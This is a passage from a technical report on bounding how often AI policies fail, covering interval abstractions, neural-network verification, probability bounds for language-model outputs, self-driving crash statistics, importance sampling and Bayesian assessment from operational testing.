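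Transition estimates are worthwhile when the tester can reuse them. The ranges describe the environment rather than the policy, so the same samples can give bounds for every policy in the model. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, all these bounds hold simultaneously, even if the tester looks at them before choosing a policy. Testing with complete runs requires new runs for each new policy, and each policy needs its own share of the error budget. It also doesn't work if some runs never end.

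The other favourable case is when the simulator can start in any state and the tester knows part of how the environment behaves. Suppose the tester knows that the robot reaches a narrow bridge in exactly one run in 1,000 and can fail only there. If the robot falls in 100 of 1,000 tests started at the bridge, its failure probability is between 0.082 and 0.120 on the bridge and between 0.000082 and 0.00012 overall, at 95% confidence. The tester would need about a million complete runs from the usual start to see 100 failures.

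## Policies with continuous, visual or text inputs

Querying a policy state by state requires a finite list of states. But a robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, and a camera or a language model can produce far too many images or texts to list. To get more than a count of failed runs, a tester has to use a finite abstraction and widen the bounds to account for the differences it leaves out.

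### Cutting a continuous space into regions

Suppose a robot stands on a platform, $x$ metres from the edge, with $x$ between 0 and 1. Its policy steps forward with probability $0.4x$ and otherwise backs away to safety. A forward step covers half a metre, so the robot falls if it steps forward from $x < 0.5$. Its failure probability is $0.4x$ for $x < 0.5$ and 0 otherwise. If all starting positions are equally likely, the overall failure probability is 0.05.

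Now treat the whole platform as one region. The probability of stepping forward varies from 0 to 0.4 within it, so the region needs a range for this action probability. It also needs a range for the transition that follows, because a forward step causes a fall from some positions and not from others. The result is an interval MDP with bounds of 0 and 0.4. Cutting the platform into equal regions changes them as follows:

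| Regions | Bounds, all starts equally likely | Upper bound from the worst start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.133 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.025 to 0.075 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.0375 to 0.0625 | 0.2 |

Three regions give looser bounds than two because the middle one contains the point $x = 0.5$, where the result of a forward step changes. Good refinement methods therefore choose which regions to split, and where. Splitting the safe half of the platform further would not tighten the bounds.

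Longer runs also loosen the bounds in another way, because the abstraction does not record where in a region the robot is. Suppose a robot moves 0.1 metres per step along a one-metre corridor, which the tester has divided into four regions. In the abstraction, the robot can stay in its region or enter the next one at each step. A real robot starting in the first region needs eight to ten steps to leave the corridor, but in the abstraction it can leave in four or stay forever.

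The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Dividing each variable into eight intervals gives 64 regions for a pendulum, which has two variables (angle and speed), and 4,096 for a cart balancing a pole, which has four.

### Reading the policy's weights

In early work, Bacci and Parker's *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a policy network's weights to prove which actions it takes throughout a region of states. Sampling cannot prove this because it checks only some points in the region. The policies were deterministic and had three layers of 64 neurons. The randomness came from a fault that executed an action twice with probability 0.2. The program bounded the network's output over a box of states and kept halving the box until it could prove that, in each piece, the policy either always took a given action or never did.

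For runs of seven steps, the pendulum model had up to about 160,000 abstract states, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took roughly 50 minutes. The cart-pole model had up to 75,000 abstract states and took 30 minutes. For some of the pendulum's start states, the upper bound on the failure probability was 0.

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) extends the method to policies that choose actions at random, using interval MDPs. An optimisation program finds the lowest and highest scores the network can give each action within a region, and these scores bound the action's probability. The method splits a region until no action's probability range is wider than a chosen threshold. To save time, it can also merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it. The table shows some of the results for networks with two layers of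 32 or 64 neurons.

| Task | Steps | Regions | Threshold | Merging | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, narrow range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | No | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball, wide range of starts | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
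| Cruise control | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Cruise control | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | No | 0.057 | 69 |

These were typically the longest runs the program could handle in three hours. The three cruise-control rows are for the same policy, so the twentyfold difference between their bounds comes entirely from the abstraction.

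The bounds depend on a formula that appears to contain a mistake. An action's highest possible probability comes from combining its highest score with the lowest scores of the other actions, but the printed formula uses 1 minus those lowest scores. If two actions have scores of exactly 2 and 0, the first has probability 0.88, but the formula gives an upper limit of 0.73. A program that followed the formula could report upper bounds that are too low.

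Bacci and Parker obtain only upper bounds because their abstraction is pessimistic wherever it is imprecise. They count a region as failed if any state in it has failed, and they assume the worst part of each region. Using the most favourable transition probabilities would not give a lower bound, because these two assumptions would remain. A valid lower bound would require counting a region as failed only if every state in it had failed, and assuming the best part of each region. With coarse regions, that bound would often be 0.

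Complete seven-step runs would take far less computing time, but they would bound only the average failure probability over a distribution of starting states. Bacci and Parker's bounds apply to every starting state in the chosen range.

### What newer methods compute

According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), splitting regions can require exponentially many calls to a verifier, and this problem is worse for policies with many inputs. The survey describes a shift towards methods that estimate or bound how likely a policy is to choose an unsafe action when its input varies within a region.

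*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the failure probability of a network whose input is random. The method searches for boxes of inputs that are provably safe or provably unsafe. The total probability of the unsafe boxes is a lower bound on the failure probability, and 1 minus the total for the safe boxes is an upper bound. The method uses samples to locate the border between safe and unsafe inputs, and prioritizes the most probable undecided regions.

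Marzari and Marchesini (2026) study policies with a memory in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They run the policy to find which memory states can occur in practice, and estimate how often it misbehaves, with statistical bounds on the error.

A tester can turn a bound on one decision into a bound on a run by adding it up over the run's steps, if it holds in *every* state. A bound that averages over the inputs in a region can't be added up this way, because real runs may keep returning to the worst part of the region.

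### An anytime algorithm without a grid

Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020), in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*, avoid regions by using the fact that nearby states often have similar failure probabilities. They assume that the difference between the failure probabilities of two states is at most a known constant $C$ times the distance $d$ between them. This property is called Lipschitz continuity. If the tester has bounds $\hat L(s_i)$ and $\hat U(s_i)$ at some sampled states, then every other state $s$ has the bounds

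$$L(s) = \max_i \big[\hat L(s_i) - C\, d(s, s_i)\big], \qquad U(s) = \min_i \big[\hat U(s_i) + C\, d(s, s_i)\big],$$

cut off at 0 and 1. Each round picks a state and computes the expected values of $L$ and $U$ after one step from it. These become the new bounds at that state and also tighten the bounds around it. The algorithm covers the best value over all policies, and it applies directly to the Markov chain of a fixed policy.

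The lower bounds converge to the true value under three conditions:

- The tester can measure distances, recognise failure states and approximate the expected value after a step from below.
- The sampled states eventually come arbitrarily close to every reachable state and its behaviour.
- The tester knows $C$.

For the upper bounds to converge, the tester must also be able to approximate expected values from above, and every run must eventually fail or enter a known set of states from which failure is impossible. Without the second condition, the upper bound is still correct but may not converge, as happened with the robot that waits at a door. The condition is unnecessary for runs with a step limit.

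Some assumption like a known $C$ is unavoidable. A tester who finds a failure probability of 0 at a million positions cannot exclude a narrow spike between two of them where the robot always fails. If $C$ is known, such a spike must be at least $2/C$ wide, so a tester who samples finely enough will find it. Even a complete description of the system would not solve the problem in general. Grover and colleagues note that a single real number can encode the whole memory of a computer program, so deciding whether a run reaches a failure becomes as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary program halts, which no algorithm can do in all cases.

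On the platform, no constant $C$ exists, because the failure probability jumps from 0.2 to 0 at $x = 0.5$. Grover and colleagues allow such jumps if the tester knows where they are and extrapolates only between them. The constant is then 0.4 below $x = 0.5$ and 0 above it. With one exact value on each side, the first at $x = 0.25$, the overall bounds are 0.025 and 0.075, the same as with four regions. If a neural policy always takes its highest-scoring action, the failure probability can also jump wherever that action changes, and testers rarely know all these places.

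The number of samples needed still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, $C = 1$ and the sampled values are exact. Getting the bounds within 0.01 of each other everywhere then takes about 100 evenly spaced samples for one variable and 100 million for four. Grover and colleagues present their algorithm mainly as a theoretical result. Their prototype solved one- and two-dimensional navigation problems.

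### Ranges from recorded disturbances

The tester often knows how a vehicle responds to its controls but not how the wind is distributed. Badings and colleagues, who computed the drone policies tested earlier, build interval MDPs for this case. They record samples of the disturbance, count how many would carry the drone into each region, and turn the counts into PAC ranges. Because they also design the controller, they can make it aim for the same point from anywhere in a region, so that one count applies to the whole region.

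This simplification does not apply to a trained policy, which may steer differently from each position. The tester can still compute an area that contains every position the drone could reach from the region without wind, and shift this area by each recorded gust. Suppose that the shifted area lies entirely inside an obstacle for 12 of 1,000 gusts, and at least touches the obstacle for 31. The probability of a collision from any position in the region is then at least the probability that the shifted area lies entirely inside the obstacle, and at most the probability that it touches the obstacle. With Clopper-Pearson limits at $\delta = 0.05$, the range is 0.006 to 0.044. More gusts would narrow it only to about 0.012 to 0.031, the two observed frequencies, and narrowing it further requires smaller regions.

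*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) surveys this and other ways of building abstractions from data. If the response to the controls is also unknown, the tester again needs a limit on how fast it can change. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) assumes a known Lipschitz constant for unknown nonlinear systems. The safety margin from this constant can add transitions that never occurred in the data. Their probability ranges start at 0, like the range for the waiting robot's door.

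### Camera images

The space of images is too large to divide into regions. Using eight brightness levels per pixel, an 84-by-84 image would give about $10^{6372}$ regions. Peper and colleagues instead divide the physical state space into tiles and treat the camera and perception network as a source of random error. In each tile, they collect position estimates and compute a Clopper-Pearson confidence interval for the probability of each size of error. The known policy and physics determine where the system can go after each estimate.

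The first test used artificial noise instead of images. An agent had to reach a waypoint within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. The model had 576 tiles, with 200 estimates in each, and gave an upper bound of 0.31 on the failure probability from the usual start. Yet the agent succeeded in all 1,000 complete runs, and those runs alone give an upper bound of 0.0053 at 99% confidence.

In a separate comparison, smaller tiles gave lower upper bounds: 0.964 at a width of 1.0, 0.933 at 0.8 and 0.305 at 0.75. Peper and colleagues also report 0.0002 at a width of 0.5, but that figure is doubtful because their main results for tiles of that width range from 0.16 to 0.31, depending on the start.

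The second test used images of a car that has to gain enough speed to climb a hill. Building the model took about five minutes with 1,008 tiles and 100 images per tile. The published upper bound on the probability of failing to reach the top within 200 steps is 0.0009, but it applies to starts where the car is already close to the top and near full speed.

These ranges describe the average error over the sampled positions in a tile. If perception is worse in one corner and the policy tends to pass through that corner, the actual error rate can lie outside the range. Smaller tiles reduce this problem but require more images.

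### Language models as policies over text

When a language model generates a response, the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one). The transition probabilities are the model's next-token probabilities, so a tester with access to them can compute the exact probability of any response. Gross and colleagues instead treated a whole reply as one action in an environment separate from the text.

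The possible responses form a tree that is too large to explore completely. With 2,700 tokens and a length of 20, it has more than $10^{68}$ branches. But partial exploration already gives certain bounds. Let $F$ be the total probability of the responses found so far that fail, and $G$ the total for those that pass. Then

$$F \le p \le 1 - G ,$$

and the gap is the probability of everything unexplored. If $F = 0.03$ and $G = 0.90$, the failure probability is between 0.03 and 0.10. Further exploration can only raise $F$ and $G$, so the bounds are anytime.

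*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies model checking to a limited part of this tree. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses signals inside the network to search for harmful responses. Misleading signals make the search less efficient, but $F$ remains valid. $F$ alone can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

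Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) turn the tree into a Markov chain in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. They cut off every token with a probability below 0.5%, every path whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and every response still unfinished at 20 tokens. The chain sends the lost probability to separate end states, so the amount lost is known. They add this amount to the probability of any outcome in the chain to get an upper bound on that outcome's probability.

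The first model was a small network with a vocabulary of 53 tokens that plans how to manufacture a part. One version was correct on all test parts when it always chose the most probable token. When it sampled tokens from its distribution instead, its average probability of producing a valid plan was at least 0.974, so its average failure probability was between 0 and 0.026. The average chain had only 18 states. Cutting off fewer tokens reduced the lost probability only to about 0.019, because the model spreads the rest over many very unlikely continuations.

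The second model, with 87 million weights and about 2,700 tokens, generates molecular formulas. The chains had 13,150 states on average and took about nine minutes each to build and check. For the 90 of 200 prompts that led to at least one valid molecule, complete formulas had a total probability of 0.248 and valid ones 0.084. The probability of not getting a valid molecule is therefore between 0.16 and 0.92. Spieker and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the length limit, but by their own figures this accounts for only about 0.02. Most of the missing probability belongs to unlikely tokens or malformed formulas. Losing 5% of the probability at every step removes 64% of it after 20 steps.

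Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) apply the approach to much larger models in *BEAVER*. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished text. They prove that no other order needs fewer steps to explore every text more probable than a chosen tolerance. This is because a text is never more probable than its beginning, so the program reaches every text above the tolerance before any below it.

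One of their tasks is to bound how often a model continues a provocative prompt with text that an automatic classifier rates as toxic. Responses were at most 32 tokens long. The table gives the average bounds over 300 prompts and the number of prompts for which the bounds did not establish whether the probability of a toxic response exceeded 10%.

| Model | Weights | Probability of a toxic response | Gap | Undecided prompts |
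|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.092 to 0.316 | 0.22 | 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 0.683 to 0.969 | 0.29 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14 billion | 0.606 to 0.996 | 0.39 | 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 0.214 to 0.434 | 0.22 | 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 0.763 to 0.978 | 0.22 | 20 |

The tolerance was 0.001, but the gaps are hundreds of times larger because each is the combined probability of very many texts, each below the tolerance. Each prompt took about two minutes on one or two high-end processors.

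For the four larger models, the program evaluated the network about 450 to 600 times per prompt. The same number of evaluations would produce only about 16 complete responses of 32 tokens, and a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from these would usually be 0.4 to 0.5 wide. At this budget, the tree gives tighter bounds, which also hold with certainty. With more computing time, sampling complete responses becomes the better method. The interval from 10,000 responses would be at most about 0.02 wide, while tightening the tree's bounds requires finding more and more texts of lower and lower probability.

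A tester can combine both kinds of bound to estimate failure over a distribution of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their 300 prompts at random from a large set of requests and adversarial instructions. For the 70-billion-weight model, the lower bounds averaged 0.763. Hoeffding's margin for 300 prompts at $\delta = 0.05$ is 0.078, so the model's failure probability over the whole set is at least 0.68 with 95% confidence.

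If a language model also uses tools, its environment includes those tools as well as the text. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) puts a Clopper-Pearson bound on each tool's failure rate and computes the worst case for the whole agent. For example, if two filters each miss private data at most 2% of the time, both could miss the same item up to 2% of the time, rather than the 0.04% that would hold if their failures were independent.

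### When only complete runs are practical

The tree is impractical for long responses. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at every step, the most likely response of 32 tokens has a probability of 0.034. For 1,000 tokens it is about $10^{-46}$, so exploring single responses leaves the gap close to 1. The exception is a failure that becomes certain early, such as a toxic first sentence, because every continuation then counts as a failure. The tree also requires next-token probabilities, so a tester cannot use it on a remote service that does not provide them.

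Bounds are hard to compute from a robot policy's weights when the network is large, the run is long, or nobody can model the surroundings. Methods that read the weights have produced bounds for networks with a few dozen neurons per layer and for runs of 6 to 20 steps. The image-based method needs the true position of the car in every training picture and a formula for the car's motion. Someone testing a household robot that works from camera images for several minutes usually has neither a small network nor such a formula, and can only count failed runs. Counting works the same way for networks and images of any size.

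## Proving that failures are very rare

Showing that a policy's failure probability is below $p^*$ by counting failed runs takes about $3/p^*$ runs without a failure (the rule of three), which is a lot when $p^*$ is small. Knowing how failures happen can reduce this number much more than better statistical methods can.

### The limit of pass-or-fail results

Compare a policy that never fails with one that fails with probability exactly $p^*$. In $n$ runs the second policy has a clean record with probability $(1-p^*)^n$, and its results are then identical to those of the perfect policy. Suppose that after a clean record a method certifies "failure probability below $p^*$" with probability $a$. It then wrongly certifies the second policy with probability at least $a(1-p^*)^n$. A sound method must keep this at or below $\delta$, so

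$$a \le \frac{\delta}{(1-p^*)^n} .$$

With $\delta = 0.05$ and $n = 0.1/p^*$ runs, the denominator is about 0.905, so $a$, the probability of certifying a perfect policy, is at most 0.055. A tester could do almost as well by ignoring the runs and issuing a certificate at random 5% of the time. The limit rises to 13.6% with $1/p^*$ runs and reaches 100% at about $3/p^*$. No choice of interval or stopping rule can raise these limits, because the two policies can produce the same data.

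### Road driving

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a run. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles when the paper appeared.

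Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. The counts below are calculated from its published rates and percentages and are given with exact 95% intervals.

| Crashes with | Waymo crashes | Per million miles | 95% interval | Human drivers, per million miles |
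|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.032 | 0.21 |

Three crashes are too few to determine the rate of serious crashes precisely, so the upper end of that interval is 14 times the lower end. But even the upper end is far below the human rate, which would have produced about 58 such crashes over the same distance.

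The mileage does not settle the question about deaths. Waymo's last category combines deaths with serious injuries. If none of the three crashes was fatal, the one-sided upper bound would be 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just above the 1.09 that Kalra and Paddock used. If all three were fatal, it would be 2.9. (The comparison is rough, because the national figure counts deaths instead of crashes and includes motorways.)

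An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers a shorter distance. Over about 50 million driverless miles, it found 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. The researchers could not compute a rate for other companies because those companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage.

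### Testing a failure in stages

Many failures require several things to go wrong in turn. Suppose a drone crashes only if it loses its position signal and then chooses a wrong escape route, each with probability 0.01, so its failure probability is 0.0001. Suppose also that the simulator can start a run at the moment the signal is lost.

The tester makes 2,000 trials of each stage, and the bad event happens 20 times in each. With half of the error budget for each stage, the Clopper-Pearson interval for either probability is 0.0057 to 0.0162. Both intervals hold together with probability at least 0.95, and multiplying their ends gives

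$$0.0057^2 \approx 0.00003 \;\le\; p \;\le\; 0.0162^2 \approx 0.0003 .$$

The same number of complete runs would contain no crash 67% of the time. The two-sided interval would then be 0 to 0.0009, so its upper end is more than three times as high. The lower bound from the staged test is positive even though no run went all the way from the usual start to a crash. This doesn't contradict the limit on pass-or-fail testing, because the tester also observed lost signals and knew that every crash begins with one. (A tester who wants to stop at any time can use a confidence sequence for each stage.)

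Multilevel splitting extends this idea to many stages. The tester chooses a measure of how close a run is to failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and sets a series of levels. Whenever a run reaches the next level, the simulator saves its state and starts several new runs from there. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that get from each level to the next.

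The reduction in trials grows as failures become rarer. Suppose a failure has probability $10^{-6}$ and requires six successive events, each with probability 0.1. If each event happens in 100 of 1,000 independent trials, the 95% interval for the product is about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.3 \times 10^{-6}$. Getting the same upper bound from complete runs would take about 700,000 runs without a failure, compared with 6,000 short trials. For a fixed relative accuracy, the total number of short trials grows roughly with the square of the number of events in the sequence. Going from a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ would therefore take about four times as many short trials, but a million times as many complete runs.

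These bounds are sound only if every failing run passes through every level. If the drone can also crash because a motor stops, a calculation based on lost signals leaves those crashes out, so the upper bound can be too low.

The later stages must also start from the right distribution of states. Suppose 20 runs reach the second stage in different states, and the tester starts 100 new runs from each. If 5% of all such states lead to certain failure and the others are harmless, the second-stage probability is 0.05. But there is a 36% chance that all 20 states are harmless. The 2,000 new runs then contain no failure, and a Clopper-Pearson interval would put the probability below 0.0022. The interval is wrong because the 2,000 runs share 20 starting states and so are not independent. One remedy is to repeat the whole procedure with fresh runs and compute the interval from the separate estimates.

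### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in testing and corrects for this afterwards. Instead of drawing a run's random ingredients $x$ from their real distribution $D$, the tester draws them from another distribution $Q$. Each failure then counts with the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)} ,$$

and the estimate is the total weight of the failed runs divided by $n$. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. The average contribution of a run is

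$$\sum_x Q(x)\, \frac{D(x)}{Q(x)}\, F(x) = \sum_x D(x)\, F(x) = p ,$$

so the estimate is correct on average. This requires $Q(x) > 0$ for every failing $x$ that can occur under $D$.

Suppose strong gusts occur in one run in 500 and the policy fails in 5% of those runs, so $p = 0.0001$. The tester makes gusts strong in half of 2,000 runs. A failure in a strong gust has weight $0.002/0.5 = 0.004$. If there are 50 such failures and no others, the estimate is $50 \times 0.004 / 2{,}000 = 0.0001$. Two thousand ordinary runs would probably have contained no failures.

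The lower bound improves just as much. The failure rate in strong gusts is at least 0.037, so the overall failure probability is at least 0.000075. If the tester knows that the policy cannot fail in calm weather, the upper bound is 0.00013. Otherwise, the 1,000 calm runs show only that the failure rate there is at most 0.0037, and the overall upper bound is 0.0038. This is worse than the 0.0015 from 2,000 ordinary runs without a failure.

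No choice of $Q$ can avoid this problem. We can divide all possible runs into $1/p^*$ groups, each with probability $p^*$ under $D$. The groups' probabilities under $Q$ add up to 1, so at least one group has probability at most $p^*$ under $Q$. If the policy fails in exactly that group, testing with $Q$ is at least as likely to miss the failures as ordinary testing with the same number of runs. Importance sampling can therefore greatly reduce the number of runs needed for an upper bound only when something else rules out failures in the conditions that $Q$ rarely samples.

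### When weighted estimates support a bound

The tester can still compute a sound interval without such knowledge if the weights have a known maximum $W$. Each run's score, $w(x)F(x)$, lies between 0 and $W$ and has mean $p$. Dividing the scores by $W$ puts them between 0 and 1, with mean $p/W$. Hoeffding's inequality or a betting method bounds that mean, and multiplying the bounds by $W$ gives bounds on $p$. With betting, the tester can change $Q$ between runs if each new $Q$ depends only on earlier results. But the tester has to know $D(x)$ and $Q(x)$. If strong gusts really occur in one run in 250, the weights in the example are half what they should be.

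Very large weights are dangerous because the estimate can be far too low while looking precise. Suppose low sun blinds the drone's camera in 0.04% of real runs and always causes a crash, which raises the true failure probability to 0.0005. The tester's $Q$ includes low sun only once in a million runs, so each low-sun run has a weight of 400. A test of 10,000 runs has a 99% chance of including no low sun, and its estimate is then about 0.0001, five times too low. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single low-sun crash adds 0.04 to the estimate, which makes the average over many tests correct. A sound interval that uses $W = 400$ would have an upper end of at least 0.12, which is correct but too high to be useful.

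A simple precaution is to draw half of the runs from $D$ and half from the distribution that makes dangerous runs more likely. The combined $Q(x)$ is then at least half of $D(x)$, so no weight exceeds 2. The upper bound needs at most about twice as many runs as ordinary testing, and the lower bound still benefits from the runs drawn from the second distribution.

Some methods seek only an upper bound and look for conditions in which failure is impossible. Suppose gust speed is the only random factor, each speed leads to a fixed outcome, and a stronger gust never prevents a crash that a weaker one would cause. One safe run at 20 metres per second then proves that all weaker gusts are safe. If only one run in 20,000 has a stronger gust, this single test shows that the failure probability is at most 0.00005. The method gives no lower bound, since the policy may survive stronger gusts too. It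 is also hard to defend the assumption that stronger gusts are more dangerous for a neural network, which might land safely in a storm but crash in a moderate breeze.

### Searching for failures with a learned predictor

To choose a good $Q$, the tester needs to know where the policy is likely to fail, which is hard to learn from a policy that almost never fails. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, an early DeepMind study, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used weaker versions of the same policy from earlier in training, which failed more often. They trained a network on the records of those versions' runs to predict the failure probability $f(x)$ from a run's start condition $x$.

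They used the predictor in two ways. To find a failure quickly, they drew 1,000 or 10,000 start conditions, ran the policy from the one with the highest $f(x)$, and repeated this until it failed. To estimate the failure probability, they used importance sampling with $Q(x)$ proportional to $D(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root minimises the variance if $f$ is accurate, because the variance depends on

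$$\sum_x \frac{D(x)^2 f(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

A start condition from which the policy fails 100 times as often therefore receives only 10 times as many extra runs.

They tested this on a simulated racing car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated humanoid, which failed if it fell over. The first two rows below show medians over five policies.

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Expected runs to the first failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
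| Expected runs to the first failure, with predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Runs for an estimate within a factor of 3, random starts | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs for an estimate within a factor of 3, with predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The humanoid policy trained for just under 300,000 runs, and the same number of random tests would have found no failure about 7% of the time. In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the policy. Random testing found no failure in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. Using the predictor, they selected a policy more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

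The last row of the table gives the number of runs after which 95% of estimates were within a factor of 3 of the true value, not the number needed to prove a bound. Uesato and colleagues knew the true value from 5 million ordinary runs of the car and 20 million of the humanoid. Someone with only the 15,000 runs could not check how close their estimate was. Uesato and colleagues take the good results as evidence that the predictor missed no important kind of failure, since the estimates would otherwise have varied widely. That is reasonable for many estimates compared with a known answer, but a single estimate that misses a kind of failure can look precise, as with the low sun. They acknowledge that the method can underestimate risk in this way, and suggest running ordinary tests alongside it and using the ordinary estimate if those tests find several failures.

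The method also relies on the final policy failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new one, the predictor may direct tests away from the new one. Uesato and colleagues considered subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, but rejected it because their tests recorded only pass or fail, not how close each run came to failing.

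### Using what engineers knew before testing

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except its mileage. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a probability distribution describing what the tester believes about $p$ before testing, and updates it with the results. When tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends strongly on the prior, and engineers can rarely justify a complete prior.

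Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a partial prior. The engineers state a goal $g$ for the failure probability and their confidence $\beta$ that the system meets it. Many priors fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after testing. If there are no failures, this worst prior puts probability $\beta$ at exactly $g$ and the rest just above the claimed bound $p^*$. A clean record then does as little as possible to separate good systems from bad ones. After $n$ clean runs, the confidence that $p \le p^*$ is

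$$\frac{\beta\,(1-g)^n}{\beta\,(1-g)^n + (1-\beta)(1-p^*)^n} .$$

Setting this to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives approximately

$$n = \frac{1}{p^*-g}\,\ln\frac{19\,(1-\beta)}{\beta} .$$

Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as $p^*$ and a rate one hundred times lower as the goal. They report the mileage for $\beta = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.9$, and the other two mileages come from the formula. The last column shows how often a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would complete the distance without a death.

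| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles without a death | Chance for a car at the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 5% |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 47% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100% |

The natural objection is that the prior determines the result. At $\beta = 0.9$, the engineers are already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human, so the 69 million miles only have to make them 95% sure that it is at least as safe. A car only as safe as a human would pass the same test almost half the time, so the result is not sound in the statistical sense.

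A member of the same research group defended the approach in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to an engineering mailing list. The writer argued that ignoring prior confidence is unrealistic, because nobody would develop a car without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road. The writer also accepted that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on this prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety systems, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That is a reasonable basis for $\beta$, but someone has to defend the number, and a report should state it next to the bound. This prior also cannot support a bound below $g$, however many miles the car drives without a failure.

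After a failure, the result also depends on the lowest death rate assumed possible, which Zhao and colleagues set at $10^{-15}$ per mile to allow for events such as a burst tyre. This lowest rate has no effect if there are no deaths. After one death, the worst prior places all the good cars at this rate, where a death is almost impossible. Showing a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles then takes 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a prior that treats all rates as equally likely. If the lowest rate were $10^{-12}$, about 2.2 billion miles would be enough.

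Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that a less detailed failure log can support a stronger claim. They studied a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose it fails once after a long clean record. If the log records only that a failure occurred, enough further clean decisions can restore 95% confidence, but if it records that the failure was a false alarm, confidence can fall to 0 and never recover. This happens because the prior limits only the total failure rate, so it allows the possibility that good monitors never raise false alarms. To avoid a permanent 0, the assessor must justify a positive minimum rate for each type of failure.

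Prior knowledge can also allow tests in one setting to count as evidence in another, but they may replace only a few of the tests needed there. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a thousand failure-free scenarios in the old setting replace only about 120 in the new one when the assessor is 90% confident that the new setting is no riskier. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million clean miles in one city. Supporting the same claim in a second city requires another 19 million miles there if the assessor is 99% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, and 170 million if the assessor is 80% sure.

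### Forecasts of rare language-model behaviour

A developer may test a language model on 10,000 prompts and want to know how it will behave on a billion. One approach is to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each prompt, see how the highest probability grows with the number of prompts, and extend the trend. Suppose the highest is about 0.000001 among 100 prompts, 0.00001 among 1,000 and 0.0001 among 10,000. If the trend continues, a million prompts will include one with a probability of about 0.01, and the average over all prompts is about 0.0000002.

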